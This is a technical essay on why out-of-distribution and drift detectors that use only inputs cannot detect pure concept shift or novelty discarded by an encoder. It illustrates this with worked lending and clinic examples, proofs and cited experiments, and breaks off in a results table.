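# Why input-novelty detectors miss shifts in the input–output relationship

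## What a novelty detector measures, and what can change without it

A machine-learning model learns from past examples how inputs relate to outcomes, then predicts the outcomes of new inputs. Its predictions stay reliable only while the new data resemble the old. When the data change, the model usually keeps returning predictions without an error message. Operators therefore often run a second program that compares incoming inputs with a reference set and raises an alarm when they look unusual. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection, novelty detection or shift detection, depending on the setting. Here, an input-novelty detector is any rule that scores how unusual an input, or a batch of inputs, is relative to reference data, without using outcomes.

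Input-novelty detectors are appealing mostly because inputs are available before outcomes. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repaid, but it has the loan application from the start. However, a detector that uses only inputs can miss two kinds of failure. In the first, the correct outcome for a familiar input changes while the inputs look the same as before. In the second, the input contains something new, but the encoder (the part of a model that turns a raw input into the features that later steps use) discards it before the detector computes a score.

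### Frames

Both are failures of a frame, which is the set of variables, categories and assumed relationships that someone uses to pose a decision problem to a system. A spam filter's frame has an email's text and sender as variables, "spam" and "not spam" as categories, and an assumption that certain wording goes with spam. The term is adapted from "algorithmic frame" in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019), which means the choice of how to represent the data and what to use as labels, the recorded correct answers or outcomes for the inputs. Selbst and colleagues observed that developers judge an algorithm by its performance inside the frame and rarely examine the frame itself. One of their examples is a tool that predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date. Judges follow its recommendations only some of the time, so developers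 whose frame leaves out the judges cannot guarantee how fairly the court will treat people.

Frames come out of practical negotiation. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, spent six months with a corporate data science team and found that the staff kept renegotiating what they were trying to predict. According to *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), which builds on that fieldwork, the team reformulated its task as it discovered which data it could get and which outcomes it could predict. Sometimes the resulting representation of the problem wrongly neglects a critical part of its context, which De Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025) call a misabstraction in *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*.

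Decision theory has an older version of the same worry. The statistician Leonard Savage restricted his theory of rational choice to "small worlds", in which a decision-maker can think through every contingency in advance, and called its use anywhere else "preposterous". Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, compares this restriction with the limits of Euclidean geometry. The angles of a triangle in a field add up to 180 degrees, but those of a triangle that spans an ocean add up to more, because the earth is round. A novelty detector could flag the ocean-sized triangle because its size is unusual. It would have more trouble with a triangle of ordinary size whose angles had stopped adding up to 180 degrees, because the input itself would look familiar.

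Much the same problem arises for AI agents, which plan and act over many steps. In *Epi-Logic*, Wetzk (2026) describes agents that have the right facts but interpret them within a frame that no longer applies, so their output seems consistent and plausible. Wetzk argues that novelty signals could help check the frame but are not enough on their own. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, so only its vocabulary is useful here.

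### Kinds of shift

Some of this fits into elementary probability. Write X for the input and Y for the outcome. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of every combination of the two, and it splits into two factors:

P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X)

P(X) is the distribution of inputs, meaning which cases occur and how often. P(Y|X) is the distribution of outcomes given an input. A prediction model estimates P(Y|X), while an input-novelty detector uses only samples from P(X).

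Under covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of an online textbook on deep learning, gives the example of a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then given cartoons. A cartoon cat is still a cat, but the model was not trained on cartoons.

Under concept shift, P(Y|X) changes. *Neighborhood density estimation using space-partitioning based hashing schemes* (2025) gives the example of a reader whose interests change while the supply of news articles stays the same. A recommender that predicts clicks from articles now makes mistakes on familiar kinds of articles. The shift is "pure" because P(X) has not changed. The textbook chapter also describes the extreme version, in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped overnight while the pictures stay the same.

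In label shift, the frequencies of the outcomes change while the inputs typical of each outcome stay the same. The usual example is an illness that becomes more common while its symptoms stay the same. Suppose that 80% of flu patients have a fever and 10% of other patients do, and that the share of flu among a clinic's patients rises from 5% to 30%. The share of patients with a fever then rises from 13.5% to 31%, which a detector could notice from the intake forms. The share of feverish patients who have flu also rises, from about 30% to about 77%. So label shift normally changes P(Y|X) and counts as concept shift under the broad definition above, but unlike pure concept shift, it normally changes P(X) too.

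Real changes often combine a shift in P(X) with a shift in P(Y|X). Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, give the example of credit card fraud, where they assign holiday spending to the change in P(Y|X) and new fraud tactics to the change in P(X). One could as easily reverse these assignments, since holiday shopping changes which purchases appear, and a new tactic can make a once-innocent type of purchase suspicious. When both distributions change, an input-novelty detector may well raise an alarm, but only in response to the change in P(X).

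The literature uses all of these names inconsistently, "concept drift" most of all. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) defines it as any change in the distribution that generates the data, and calls a change in P(Y|X) real drift and a change in P(X) virtual drift. Khan and Sadaoui likewise define it as a change in the joint distribution P(X,Y). *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on educational software, reserves the term for a change in P(Y|X) while P(X) stays the same. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) treats concept drift, concept shift and conditional shift as synonyms. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) also counts the arrival of new categories of objects as concept shift.

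The distinction matters in practice. A vendor's claim that a product "detects concept drift without labels" can be true in the first sense but not in the pure sense, because real drift "is not visible from unlabeled input marginals alone" (*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, 2026). The right response also differs. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, recommends retraining the model when P(Y|X) has changed, and reweighting or recalibrating when only P(X) has changed, because retraining in the second case uses labels for little or no gain.

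A shift is harmful if it raises the deployed model's error and benign if it does not. The kind of shift does not determine whether it is harmful. Covariate shift is benign if the new inputs fall where the model already predicts well, and a change in P(Y|X) can even lower the error if outcomes move towards the model's predictions. Most detectors measure how much the data have changed, although operators normally care about whether the change is harmful.

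This notation doesn't capture everything that can be wrong with a frame. Selbst and colleagues argue that describing a move from one social context to another as a shift in the joint distribution of features and labels leaves out too much. A frame can also be wrong from the first day, for example because the developers chose a poor target variable, and the system can then do harm without any shift in distribution.

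### Families of detectors

Detectors that judge one input at a time all compute a score from the input and raise an alarm if the score crosses a threshold. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2025) formulates this as a statistical test with a sample of one. Families of detectors differ in how they compute the score.

Feature-distance methods take the encoder's output and measure how far it lies from the features of the training data. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class,

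d(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c),

where e(x) is the feature vector, μ_c is the average feature vector of class c, and Σ describes how the features normally spread, so that a deviation in a direction of little normal variation counts for more.

Confidence methods use the probabilities a classifier assigns to its categories to measure its confidence, and treat low confidence as a sign of novelty. The best-known score is the highest of those probabilities, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016).

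Density methods fit a model of P(X), often on the raw input, and score an input by how improbable it is under that model. Reconstruction methods, which are closely related, compress and rebuild the input, or add noise and remove it, and use the reconstruction error as the score.

The first two families may not measure novelty at all. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that they measure whether the features are atypical or whether the classifier is unsure which of its known categories to choose. For example, a model that has only learned to separate cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane as a cat or a dog if the airplane happens to share the features that separate the two animals.

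Two-sample tests check whether a batch of recent inputs and a batch of reference inputs could have come from the same distribution. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) reduces each image to a few numbers, then compares the two batches, for instance by the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. Another version trains a classifier to tell recent inputs from reference inputs. If it beats chance on held-out examples, the distributions differ.

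Single-input and batch detectors catch different things. If the share of a clinic's patients who are over sixty rises from half to four-fifths, no individual patient is unusual, and only a comparison of batches shows the change. A single-input detector may flag one cartoon among ten thousand photographs, but a batch comparison misses it. Rabanser and colleagues say that their batch tests cannot decide whether any given input is in or out of distribution. Batches also take time to fill, which delays the answer. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025), a paper on defences against manipulated inputs, suggests holding single inputs in a queue until there are enough to test.

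Some newer methods aim to flag only harmful shifts. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for models that make predictions from tables of data. The monitor briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its own predictions on a new batch while staying correct on a small set of old, labelled cases. If the model can do both easily, the new batch probably lies away from the familiar data. Across 14 datasets, the monitor matched or beat the alternatives on harmful shifts and was much less prone to false alarms on benign ones. It is still an input-novelty detector because it uses no labels from the new batch, unlike detectors that track a model's error rate, which need the outcomes.

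### Measuring a detector

The threshold sets a trade-off between false alarms and missed changes. The false-alarm rate is the probability that a test raises an alarm when nothing has changed, and power is the probability that it raises one when something has. Making alarms easier to trigger increases both. Engineers usually fix the false-alarm rate first, often at 5%, and then check the power. If power for a particular change is also 5%, the detector is useless for that change, because it raises alarms no more often than it would without the change.

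Some methods guarantee a limit on the false-alarm rate. Nguyen and colleagues run their procedure on K batches of known normal data and compare the result for a new batch with those K results. For a target level α, the false-alarm rate is then at most α + 1/(K+1), which is 6% for α = 5% and K = 99. The bound assumes that the settings are fixed in advance and that normal batches at deployment are statistically interchangeable with the calibration batches. It does not cover power, which depends on the shift.

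Research papers often avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots power against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that the detector scores a random shifted case above a random normal one. Suppose three normal inputs score 1, 2 and 4, and two shifted inputs score 3 and 5. Of the six possible pairs, the shifted input scores higher in five, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

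A detector's AUROC depends on which shifted cases are chosen for the benchmark. Jaziri and colleagues, for example, consider only covariate shift and new classes, because both act directly on the inputs. That scope is sensible for their purpose, but a high score on such a benchmark is no evidence of how well a detector handles pure concept shift.

### A lender with two types of applicant

The textbook chapter describes a lender whose model finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay and applicants in sneakers default. Once the lender acts on this, all applicants wear Oxfords, and shoes no longer predict repayment. This lender can at least see the inputs change, because more applicants wear Oxfords than before. In a simpler case, the relationship between inputs and repayment could change while the inputs stayed the same, and the lender would get no such warning.

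Suppose a lender sees applicants of two equally common types, A and B. The type is the only input to its model, and the outcome is whether the applicant repays. The model approves A and refuses B. Then type A applicants start repaying far less often, perhaps because a large employer has closed, while the mix of applicants stays the same.

| Applicant type | Share of applicants, before and after | Repays, before | Repays, after | Model's decision |
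|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 90% | 50% | Approve |
| B | 50% | 10% | 10% | Refuse |

P(X) stays at one half for each type, and P(Y|X) changes only for type A, so this is a pure concept shift. We assume for now that the lender can know whether each applicant would repay, including those it refuses. A real lender cannot observe this for refused applicants, because they have no loan to repay.

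## Proofs that some shifts leave no trace in the inputs

In the last example, type A applicants now repay less often. The lender cannot detect this change by collecting more applications or using a better statistic, because applications without outcomes carry no information about it. The proof takes four steps and covers every detector that uses only inputs.

### The equal-marginals proof

The marginal distribution of the inputs, P(X), is the joint distribution P(X,Y) summed over all outcomes Y. For a pure concept shift, let P₀ be the distribution before the change and P₁ the distribution after it, and assume for simplicity that cases are independent draws.

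1. The detector has a recent batch of m inputs. It may also have old inputs, old labels, models that someone trained on them, and a source of random numbers. Everything except the recent batch either dates from before the change or has nothing to do with it, so its distribution is the same whether or not the change happens.
2. Without the change, the probability of a particular batch x₁, …, xₘ is P₀(x₁) · … · P₀(xₘ). With the change, it is P₁(x₁) · … · P₁(xₘ).
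3. In a pure concept shift, P₁(x) = P₀(x) for every input x. The two products are therefore equal for every possible batch and every m.
4. The detector computes a statistic T from the material in step 1 and raises an alarm if T exceeds a threshold t. That material has the same distribution in both cases, so T does too, and P(T > t | change) = P(T > t | no change).

The left side of the last equation is the test's power, and the right side is its false-alarm rate. So a test with a 5% false-alarm rate has 5% power against any pure concept shift, regardless of batch size. For the same reason, a detector that scores single inputs has an AUROC of 0.5 for such shifts.

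Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) also say in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* that a detector without labels can find drift only if P(X) changes.

The proof assumes independent inputs only for convenience, but without independence, the whole sequence of inputs must keep its old distribution. If type A applicants started arriving in clusters after the employer closed, a detector could pick up the clusters even if the overall share of type A applicants stayed at one half. The result also depends on which features X includes. The closure can be a pure concept shift for a lender with a short application form, but a lender that also recorded employment status would probably see an input shift, with more applicants out of work.

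### Confidence, activations and disagreement

A fixed model's own uncertainty is no better than a comparison of raw inputs at detecting these shifts, because it too depends only on the input. For a fixed model f, the confidence max f_k(x), the largest probability that f gives to any category k, is a function of x. So is the entropy, −Σ f_k(x) log f_k(x), which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the categories. The same holds for the activations in any internal layer and for the disagreement between several fixed models, so Step 4 applies to all of them. A well-trained version of the lender's model gives type A a 90% chance of repaying before the employer closes, and still gives it 90% afterwards, when the true figure is 50%.

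The argument also covers the monitor by Nguyen and colleagues, which retrains part of the model on each new batch. The retraining uses no labels from that batch, so the monitor's result still depends only on the material in step 1. Their null hypothesis, under which the test should not raise an alarm, is that the new inputs come from the old input distribution. A pure concept shift satisfies this hypothesis, so their limit on false alarms (6% in the earlier example) also caps the monitor's chance of detecting such a shift. They accordingly list concept shift as out of scope.

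A model that someone keeps updating with recent outcomes is an exception because the new labels can change its confidence, but the monitor is then using labels indirectly.

Some methods estimate a model's accuracy on unlabelled data. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes one called average thresholded confidence. On old labelled data, it finds the confidence threshold at which the share of cases below the threshold equals the model's error rate. It then uses the share of new cases below that threshold as an estimate of the new error rate. On many benchmarks, this works well, and the estimates are two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The best version was off by an average of 0.8 percentage points on natural variants of the ImageNet photographs, but its average error ranged from about 7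 to 18 points on new subpopulations, such as breeds of animal absent from training. Under a pure concept shift, the share of cases below the threshold stays the same, so the estimate does too, however far the accuracy has fallen.

### A million applications

Before the employer closes, the lender's model is right about the 90% of type A applicants who repay and the 90% of type B applicants who do not, so its accuracy is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 90%. After the closure, its accuracy falls to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 70%.

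Suppose the lender counts the type A applicants among a million new applications. The expected count is 500,000, with a standard deviation of √(1,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 500. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate raises an alarm when the count differs from 500,000 by more than about 980. This happens in 5% of batches both before and after the closure.

The test is very sensitive to changes in the inputs. If the share of type A applicants rose from 50% to 50.3%, the expected count would rise by 3,000, or six standard deviations, which would almost certainly raise an alarm. Without the closure, accuracy would stay at 90% despite that rise, because the model was equally accurate for both types. The lender would therefore get an alarm for a harmless change, even though the test gives no useful warning of the serious change caused by the closure.

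A few repayment outcomes would help the lender much more. The lender expects 18 of 20 type A applicants to repay. If it raises an alarm whenever 15 or fewer do, the false-alarm rate is 4.3%, and the chance of detecting the shift after the closure is 99.4%.

### Where the lost accuracy comes from

An identity that Nguyen and colleagues prove shows which cases account for the 20 lost points:

accuracy before − accuracy after = E_p₀[(r(x,y) − 1) · error(x,y)]

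Here error(x,y) is 1 if the model is wrong on the case (x,y) and 0 if it is right. The density ratio r(x,y) = p₁(x,y)/p₀(x,y) is how common a combination of input and outcome is after the change, divided by how common it was before. E_p₀ is the average over the old distribution.

The proof rewrites an average over new data as a weighted average over old data. The accuracy gap is the new error rate minus the old one. The new error rate is the sum of p₁(x,y) · error(x,y) over all cases, which equals E_p₀[r · error], where r(x,y) = p₁(x,y)/p₀(x,y). Subtracting the old error rate, E_p₀[error], gives a gap of E_p₀[(r − 1) · error]. Dividing by p₀ requires that every combination of input and outcome that occurs after the change was also possible before it.

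For the lender, the calculation has four rows:

| Case | Share before (p₀) | Share after (p₁) | Ratio r | Model wrong? | Contribution p₀ · (r − 1) · error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, repays | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.56 | No | 0 |
| A, defaults | 0.05 | 0.25 | 5 | Yes | 0.20 |
| B, repays | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | Yes | 0 |
| B, defaults | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1 | No | 0 |

The contributions add up to 0.20, which matches the fall from 90% to 70%. Type A applicants who default are now five times as common and account for the entire fall.

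The ratio r is for inputs and outcomes together, and it splits into two factors:

r(x,y) = [p₁(x)/p₀(x)] · [p₁(y|x)/p₀(y|x)]

The lender can estimate only the factor p₁(x)/p₀(x) from unlabelled applications, and this factor is 1 for both types. If the lender used it in place of r, the calculated loss would be zero.

The identity breaks down the accuracy gap, but it also holds for shifts that a detector finds easily, so it does not by itself prove that the loss is undetectable. Nguyen and colleagues cite it as the reason no monitor of a model's features can be perfectly calibrated to harm. That conclusion also requires two situations with the same inputs and different losses. The lender's business with and without the closure is such a pair. The loss is 20 points in one case and zero in the other, and by the equal-marginals proof every input-novelty detector raises alarms equally often in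 both.

### Alarms without harm

The same identity explains the opposite mistake, in which a detector correctly reports new inputs and the operator wrongly infers that the model has got worse. Only cases the model gets wrong contribute to the accuracy gap, so accuracy falls only if the shift makes those cases more common, and it rises if the shift makes them rarer.

Total variation, a standard measure of the size of a shift, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new probabilities. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. A different lender has a model that is right about 95% of type A applicants and 75% of type B applicants, so its accuracy is 85% when the two types are equally common. If repayment behaviour stays the same, accuracy rises to 89% when the share of type A rises to 70%, and drops to 81% when that share drops to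 30%. The total variation is 0.2 in both cases, and a test that counts type A applicants and treats surpluses and shortfalls alike raises alarms equally often for both.

In one of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments on real data, accuracy rose by 9.4 points while 12 of the 15 comparison detectors raised alarms on almost every batch.

Total variation limits the loss in accuracy only if it is calculated for inputs and outcomes together. The loss is the change in the probability of one set of cases, those the model gets wrong, and total variation is the largest such change for any set. Nguyen and colleagues give a limit of twice the total variation, which is looser than necessary. For the original lender, the total variation between the joint distributions is 0.2, which equals the loss in accuracy. The total variation between the input distributions is zero, so a small change in the inputs does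 not guarantee a small loss.

Rabanser and colleagues make a similar point about their batch tests. They write that a shift can do any amount of damage without further assumptions, but that in practice distributions change constantly and often harmlessly. To find out whether a shift is harmful, they suggest training a classifier to separate new inputs from old ones, obtaining correct labels for the inputs it most confidently classifies as new, and checking the model's predictions against those labels.

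### Assuming label shift

An operator who knows something about how the world can change may be able to rule out invisible shifts. The best-developed case is label shift. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, prove that under three conditions, the outcome frequencies have changed if and only if the distribution of the model's predictions has changed:

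- P(X|Y), the distribution of inputs for each outcome, is the same as before.
- Every outcome that occurs in the new data also occurred in the training data.
- The model's confusion matrix, a table of how often it makes each prediction for each true outcome, is invertible. In effect, no outcome's pattern of predictions is a mixture of the others' patterns.

For example, suppose the earlier clinic's model predicts flu for every patient with a fever, and that 80% of flu patients and 10% of other patients have one. If q is the share of patients with flu, the share of positive predictions is 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q). If the model predicts flu for 31% of patients, the clinic can solve 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.31 to get q = 30%, without testing anyone. If fever were equally common in both groups, q would drop out of the equation and the clinic couldn't estimate it from the predictions. If the fever rates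 differed only slightly, the clinic would need a very large batch for a reliable estimate. Similarly, Lipton and colleagues' error bound grows as the confusion matrix gets closer to being non-invertible.

The label shift assumption is most plausible when the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes symptoms. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) gives the example of a classifier that predicts dengue fever from measurements such as temperature, vomiting and white blood cell count. An outbreak changes P(Y|X) as well as P(Y), so an early alarm signals that the classifier's predictions need correcting.

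If the assumption is false, the same method can give false reassurance. After the closure, the lender's overall repayment rate fell from 50% to 30%. Before that, the model approved 90% of the applicants who would repay and 10% of those who would default. It still approves half of all applicants, so the lender would solve 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.5 for q, the share who repay, and conclude that it is still 50%. This estimate is wrong because the closure broke the first of Lipton and colleagues' conditions. Type A applicants used to make up 90% of those who repay, but now make up 83%.

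Rabanser and colleagues found that tests on a model's predictions worked surprisingly well even for shifts that broke the label-shift assumption. But the shifts they simulated altered the images or the mix of classes, so P(X) changed, and their result does not extend to pure concept shift.

### One set of inputs, two explanations

Garg and colleagues state how much an operator must assume to determine a classifier's accuracy after a shift. Even if the operator knows the old joint distribution and the new input distribution perfectly, the new accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable (only one value is consistent with the data and assumptions) if and only if the data and assumptions allow only one P(Y|X) for the new cases.

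One direction is straightforward, since anyone who knows the new P(X) and P(Y|X) can calculate any classifier's accuracy. For the other, suppose that two versions of P(Y|X) both fit the data but differ for some inputs that actually occur. Consider a classifier that picks, for each input, the outcome whose probability under version one exceeds its probability under version two by the most. This classifier is more accurate under version one, so the data do not determine its accuracy. The result is stated for an arbitrary classifier because the accuracy of a particular one is sometimes identifiable even when P(Y|X) is not, for instance if the two versions differ only in how they divide probability among outcomes that the classifier never predicts.

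Assuming label shift leaves only one possible P(Y|X). So does assuming covariate shift, provided that every new input was also possible before. Under covariate shift, an operator can estimate the new accuracy by weighting each old labelled case by p₁(x)/p₀(x), so that inputs that have become more common count for more. But this estimate relies on the assumption that P(Y|X) stayed the same, and the operator cannot use it to test that assumption.

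The two assumptions can also lead to contradictory conclusions from the same data. Garg and colleagues show this with a mixture of two bell curves whose proportions change. For a simpler example, suppose more of the clinic's patients have a fever. Flu may have become more common, which is a label shift. Or the clinic may now receive more feverish patients of every kind, while a given patient with a fever is as likely to have flu as before, which is a covariate shift.

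| Situation | Patients with a fever | Flu among patients with a fever | Accuracy of predicting flu for every fever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 13.5% | 30% | 89.5% |
| After, if label shift | 31% | 77% | 87% |
| After, if covariate shift | 31% | 30% | 77% |

The intake forms are the same under both explanations, so no analysis of them can determine whether the model has lost about 2 points of accuracy or 12. Garg and colleagues conclude that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. In a simple model with one reliable feature and one misleading one, they prove that their own method tracks accuracy correctly as the misleading correlation gets stronger or weaker. But it can overestimate accuracy if the range of the reliable feature narrows.

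Knowing whether the inputs cause the output or the output causes the inputs can help an operator choose between the explanations. Covariate shift fits tasks that predict effects from causes, and label shift fits tasks that predict causes from effects.

### Learning without new labels

An older set of results concerns a more ambitious goal, which is to learn a good predictor for the new data from old labelled data and new unlabelled data. Researchers call this domain adaptation. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, study three assumptions that might make it possible:

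- The old and new input distributions are similar.
- The set of classifiers from which the learner chooses contains one with a low error on both the old and the new data.
- P(Y|X) has not changed, which is the covariate shift assumption.

They prove that, under covariate shift, neither similar inputs nor the existence of a good classifier guarantees success for an algorithm that has no labels from the new data. They also show that reweighting old cases to match the new inputs is unreliable, because it can help a great deal in one task and do serious damage in another that looks identical in the available data. This is a reason for caution about Oda's advice to reweight when only P(X) has changed.

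This only appears to conflict with Garg and colleagues, for whom covariate shift is enough if every new input was possible before. They assume perfect knowledge of the distributions, while a real learner has finite samples. If the range of possible inputs is vast, the learner may have no old labelled case near many of the new inputs, so knowing that the correct answers there have not changed helps it little. Ben-David and Urner prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions, the total amount of data required grows without limit as the range of inputs grows. They also show that in some settings, most of that data can be unlabelled inputs from the new distribution, which are often much cheaper than labels.

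None of these theorems is about raising alarms. A detector could notice a change that no algorithm could learn to handle, and a learner could cope with one that no detector had noticed. A related upper bound, which Tian (2024) presents in *Lecture 2*, links the two problems more directly. With plenty of training data, the error of the old model on the new data is at most the sum of three terms:

(lowest error on the old data) + (average change in the outcome probabilities) + (total variation between the old and new inputs)

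For the original lender these are 10%, 20% and 0%. They add up to 30%, the model's new error rate. The lender can measure the 10% on its old records and estimate the 0% from unlabelled applications. The 20% is the average of a 40-point fall for type A and no change for type B, and the lender needs outcomes to find it.

### Linked changes and delayed labels

Besides label shift, an operator might assume a link between P(X) and P(Y|X). Suppose the lender knows that the closure of a large employer always brings in more type A applicants, because people who have lost their jobs look for credit. A closure then cannot lower repayment without also changing the mix of applicants, so a test on the inputs also tests for that fall in repayment.

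The lender still could not work out from an alarm alone how much accuracy the model had lost. It would have to assume a specific relationship, for example that repayment among type A applicants falls by two percentage points for every point their share rises. If the share then rose from 50% to 60%, the lender would infer that their repayment rate had fallen from 90% to 70%, and that the model's accuracy was 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 78%. This satisfies Garg and colleagues' condition, because the assumed relationship leaves only one possible P(Y|X). The estimate is reliable only if the relationship is real, and how often P(X) and P(Y|X) change together is an empirical question.

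In many settings, labels are late rather than missing. Zliobaite (2010), in *Change with Delayed Labeling*, asks when a change is detectable under those conditions. Hofer and Krempl (2017), in *Predicting and Monitoring Changes in Scoring Data*, note that most established change-detection methods assume a supply of recent labelled data, cite Zliobaite for ideas on using unlabelled data, and ask whether a lender can wait for enough labels. The equal-marginals proof partly answers that question. A change that also alters P(X) can show up in the first batch of loan applications, but a pure concept shift is undetectable until the first outcomes it has affected arrive, no matter how many people apply in the meantime.

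## Experiments on features that the encoder discards

A pure concept shift leaves no trace in unlabelled inputs, but a new feature that the encoder discards is still present in the input, so a detector that used the whole input might find it.

Suppose the lender's application form also asks for an occupation, but the lender's encoder reduces each form to the applicant's type, A or B. Drone couriers start to apply, and no earlier form lists that occupation. Anyone who read the forms could pick out every courier, but a detector that uses only the encoder's output can do no better than chance if half the couriers are type A, the same share as among other applicants.

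### Equal features, equal scores

A feature-based detector computes a score s(e(x)), where e is the encoder. If two inputs x and x′ have the same features, so that e(x) = e(x′), they get the same score for every function s. Distances and densities in feature space therefore cannot separate the two inputs. Neither can the classifier's confidence, because the classifier computes its probabilities from the same features.

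Features rarely match exactly, so a version for whole distributions is more useful. The data-processing inequality states that processing data cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. The proof is short for total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions, P and Q, give to the same set of inputs. Every set of feature vectors corresponds to a set of inputs, namely those that the encoder maps into it. A comparison of features therefore covers only some of the sets that a comparison of inputs covers, and the largest difference among them cannot be greater:

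TV(features under P, features under Q) ≤ TV(P, Q)

The detector's power can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most the total variation distance between the feature distributions before and after the shift. This holds for any encoder, including one inside a world model (a learned model that predicts what an agent will observe next).

For the couriers, who are evenly split between the two types, the total variation is 1 between the inputs and 0 between the features, so no batch of features would be large enough to reveal the shift. If 60% of couriers were type A, the total variation between the features would be 0.1. The best AUROC for single applications would then be 0.55, but a large enough batch would reveal the extra type A applicants.

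### Why training discards information

An encoder trained on a fixed classification task could discard almost everything in a photograph without making the classifier less accurate. Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, points out that naming one of k classes takes only log₂ k bits, rounded up. That is 10 bits for 1,000 classes, while a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers.

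*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) explains why nothing prevents this. Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gives the correct class a low probability. A property that all the training classes share does not help lower this loss, so training does nothing to preserve it. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) gives the example of a model that diagnoses diseases from X-rays. Knowing that an image is an X-ray does not help with the diagnosis, but a detector would need that information to reject a holiday photograph. The paper proves that training on a single kind of image removes all such information from the features. However, the proof assumes an idealised objective that also rewards compression, so it is better evidence of a tendency than of what an ordinary network loses.

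In the extreme case, which researchers call neural collapse, the features of each class shrink to a single point, and the points for C classes span only C − 1 directions. With 512 features and ten classes, an encoder's output would vary in only nine directions and stay constant in the other 503. *Beyond the Class Subspace* describes this as excellent for classification but catastrophic for detection.

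### Earlier accounts of the problem

Researchers described several versions of this failure before anyone measured it on a large scale. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, could change the class-specific content of almost any image of a handwritten digit or an everyday object without changing the network's hidden activations, which directly shows that different inputs can have the same features. They attributed this partly to the cross-entropy loss. Because they constructed the images deliberately, the result does not show how often natural novelty disappears this way. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, later found that a common defence, training classifiers to ignore small, meaningless perturbations, made them more likely to keep the same prediction when the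 correct answer had changed.

The term "feature collapse" comes from work on uncertainty. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) studied models that combine a neural encoder with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that can become less certain far from its training data. They showed that unconstrained training makes the encoder map far-away inputs to the same features as training examples. The distance between their features is then zero, so the Gaussian process can be confident about inputs unlike any in its training data.

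A third account, the familiarity hypothesis, concerns the cases in which detectors work. Garrepalli summarises Dietterich and Guyer's argument that a common type of detector responds to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of novel ones. If so, a street scene with both a car and an unknown vehicle could look normal, because the car supplies the familiar features. *All Beings Are Equal in Open Set Recognition* (2024) reports two experiments that fit the hypothesis. For example, characters from other alphabets were harder to detect than noise for a model trained on handwritten digits. This is weak support, since almost any theory predicts that similar things are harder to tell apart. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the practical result a "familiarity trap", in which a model confidently mistakes new categories for similar ones it was trained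 on.

Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) add in *COSTARR* that the encoder keeps some useful information that is lost in the last step, where small classifier weights shrink features that do not help to separate the known classes. A detector that used the features from both before and after this step recognised unknown classes significantly better than earlier methods did. This suggests that researchers should distinguish between information that the encoder removes and information that the detector fails to use.

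### Measuring what the features retain

An oracle experiment tests whether the features contain the information needed to tell novel inputs from normal ones. The researcher trains a classifier on the features of both kinds of input, then tests it on new examples of each. Real detectors can't be trained this way because the novel inputs aren't available in advance. If the oracle fails, the features probably lack the information. If it succeeds where ordinary detectors fail, the features contain information that those detectors don't use.

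Garrepalli ran such experiments on two sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, leaving some classes out of training to serve as novelties. One encoder learned only to classify, and another also learned to reconstruct its input, which rewards keeping more detail.

| Photographs | Training task | AUROC of best ordinary detector | AUROC of best oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (6 known classes) | Classification | 0.776 | 0.905 |
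| CIFAR-10 (6 known classes) | Classification and reconstruction | 0.787 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-100 (80 known classes) | Classification | 0.717 | 0.803 |
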